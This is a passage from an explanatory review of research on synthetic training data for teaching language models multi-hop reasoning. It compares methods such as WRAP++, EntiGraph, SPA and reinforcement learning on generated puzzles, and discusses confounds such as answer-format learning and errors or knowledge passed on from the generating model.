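Tang and colleagues don't report whether the models could answer the single-fact questions behind each multi-hop question, so we can't compare the compositionality gap before and after training. Better recall of single facts could account for the whole improvement.

On the questions that Yang and colleagues used for EntiGraph, SPA scored 57.0%, EntiGraph 56.2% and Active Reading 51.8%. When Tang and colleagues repeated the EntiGraph training with its released text and code, they got 54.5%. On questions about Wikipedia passages, Active Reading came closer to SPA, scoring 90.3% against 91.3%. These comparisons come from SPA's developers, who had a reason to get the best out of their own prompts. Even so, the small differences suggest that explicitly pairing entities isn't essential,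 since varied rewriting achieves about as much on these tests.

### Learning to combine facts from puzzles

Synthetic data can teach a skill that applies beyond the facts it contains, at least under easier conditions. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on puzzles that a program generates from fixed rules. In one set, each puzzle pairs articles about 25 fictional people with a question such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" Other sets used arithmetic problems, family trees, and puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

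The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer. After training on the fictional people, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, raised its scores on real multi-hop questions by 56% to 131%, depending on the test. It also improved on new fictional worlds and on chains longer than those in its training data.

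Coverage can't explain these results, because facts about invented birdwatchers don't answer questions about real people. But the prompt contained the facts in both training and testing, and the models wrote out their reasoning. This reasoning contained the right intermediate answers more often as training went on. The models had become better at finding and chaining statements they could read, which is the easiest condition for combining facts. Kabra and colleagues didn't test whether the models also became better at combining facts from their weights, or at answering without written steps.

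Part of the gain may also come from learning the required answer format. To check this, the researchers rewarded some models only for using the right format. On HotpotQA, a set of two-hop questions about Wikipedia, the smallest model's score hardly changed, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.59 to 0.64. Training the same model on the arithmetic puzzles raised its score to 0.67, so learning the format could account for much of that model's improvement.

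The training method also mattered. When the models learned by imitating worked solutions to the arithmetic puzzles, they became much better at such puzzles, but the smallest model improved on HotpotQA only a third as much as it did with reinforcement learning, and the larger one got slightly worse. WRAP++ also trains a model to imitate worked answers. Its training text is very different from the puzzle solutions, but the result is a reason not to assume that imitating millions of chains of reasoning teaches a model to produce new ones.

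### Connections that nobody has made

WRAP++ used 242 million of the roughly 22 trillion possible pairs of Wikipedia pages, or about one in 93,000. In each pair, at least one page links directly to the other, so a Wikipedia editor had already seen a connection.

This choice makes sense for questions like the one about Russ's spouse. If Russ had a page, it would probably link to Hay's, and a question about the two pages could state where his spouse was born. But the rule for shared links would have missed Swanson's discovery because it also requires a direct link. Before 1986, pages on fish oil and Raynaud's disease might both have linked to a page on blood viscosity, but they would have had no reason to link to each other.

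Without that requirement, there would be far too many pairs. If 10,000 pages link to the same page, they alone form about 50 million pairs, most of which have nothing interesting in common. A person or program would still have to find the few worth writing about.

Choosing documents by similarity has a related problem, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, worked out for chains of concepts in legal contracts. They represented each concept as a vector and required neighbouring concepts in a chain to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. After two steps, the similarity between the two ends can be as low as

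2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02

which means they are unrelated. The researchers therefore also required every concept to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the first. That keeps a chain on its subject, but it would tend to exclude the distant connections that make a discovery surprising.

Selected chains and random ones produced equally good models when each supplied 18,000 training examples. But selection made it easier to generate those examples, because the generating model turned 94.5% of the selected chains into usable questions, compared with 22% of the random ones. Training on the resulting 80,000 examples raised a model's word overlap with the correct answers from 21.7% to 38.6%. Much of that gain must come from learning how such answers are usually worded, because the test questions were about contracts the model had never read and couldn't consult. On HotpotQA, the improvement was only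 about 0.56%, and Chen and colleagues also attribute their gains mainly to answer style.

### Errors and knowledge from the generating model

When a method uses a language model to write the text, that model does the reasoning, with the source documents in its prompt. The trained model then learns the conclusions, including any mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that random pairs led to false comparisons and superficial connections, but they give no error rate for random or linked pairs.

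Such errors can occur even when the model is given related pages or just a single page. One of Tang and colleagues' source passages describes Sunnyside, a neighbourhood of Fresno, California, and names its western boundary and two main roads. In its list of key concepts, the model turned the two roads into the eastern and southern boundaries. It also added that Fresno is the fifth-largest city in California, although the instructions said to leave out anything the passage didn't mention.

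Additions like the second one make it harder to tell what a model has learned from the documents. The composer question in *WRAP++* may be another example. An appendix lists the question's two source pages as those on Göransson and *Oppenheimer*, but the answer includes details of Zimmer's career that the generating model may have supplied from memory. If a large model writes the text and a smaller one trains on it, some of the smaller model's improvement may come from the larger model's own knowledge.

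The choice of model used to generate the text matters. With WRAP++, a larger generator added 2.6 points at the same budget, while using linked pages instead of random ones added 1.65. Tang and colleagues found that a model trained on text from GPT-4 Turbo scored 53.0% on simple questions about the EntiGraph documents, compared with 47.5% when the text came from a cheaper model.

But a stronger generator isn't always necessary. In Tang and colleagues' test on Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5 7B wrote its own training text, and its accuracy rose from 31.3% to 91.3%, almost the same as when it could read the passages. The generating model in Yang's thesis also learned from the pretraining documents without help from a more capable model, and it made fewer factual errors when trained at a larger scale. These results make it less likely that synthetic text only passes on a larger model's knowledge,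 but they don't show that the trained model can connect two documents that the generating model never read together.
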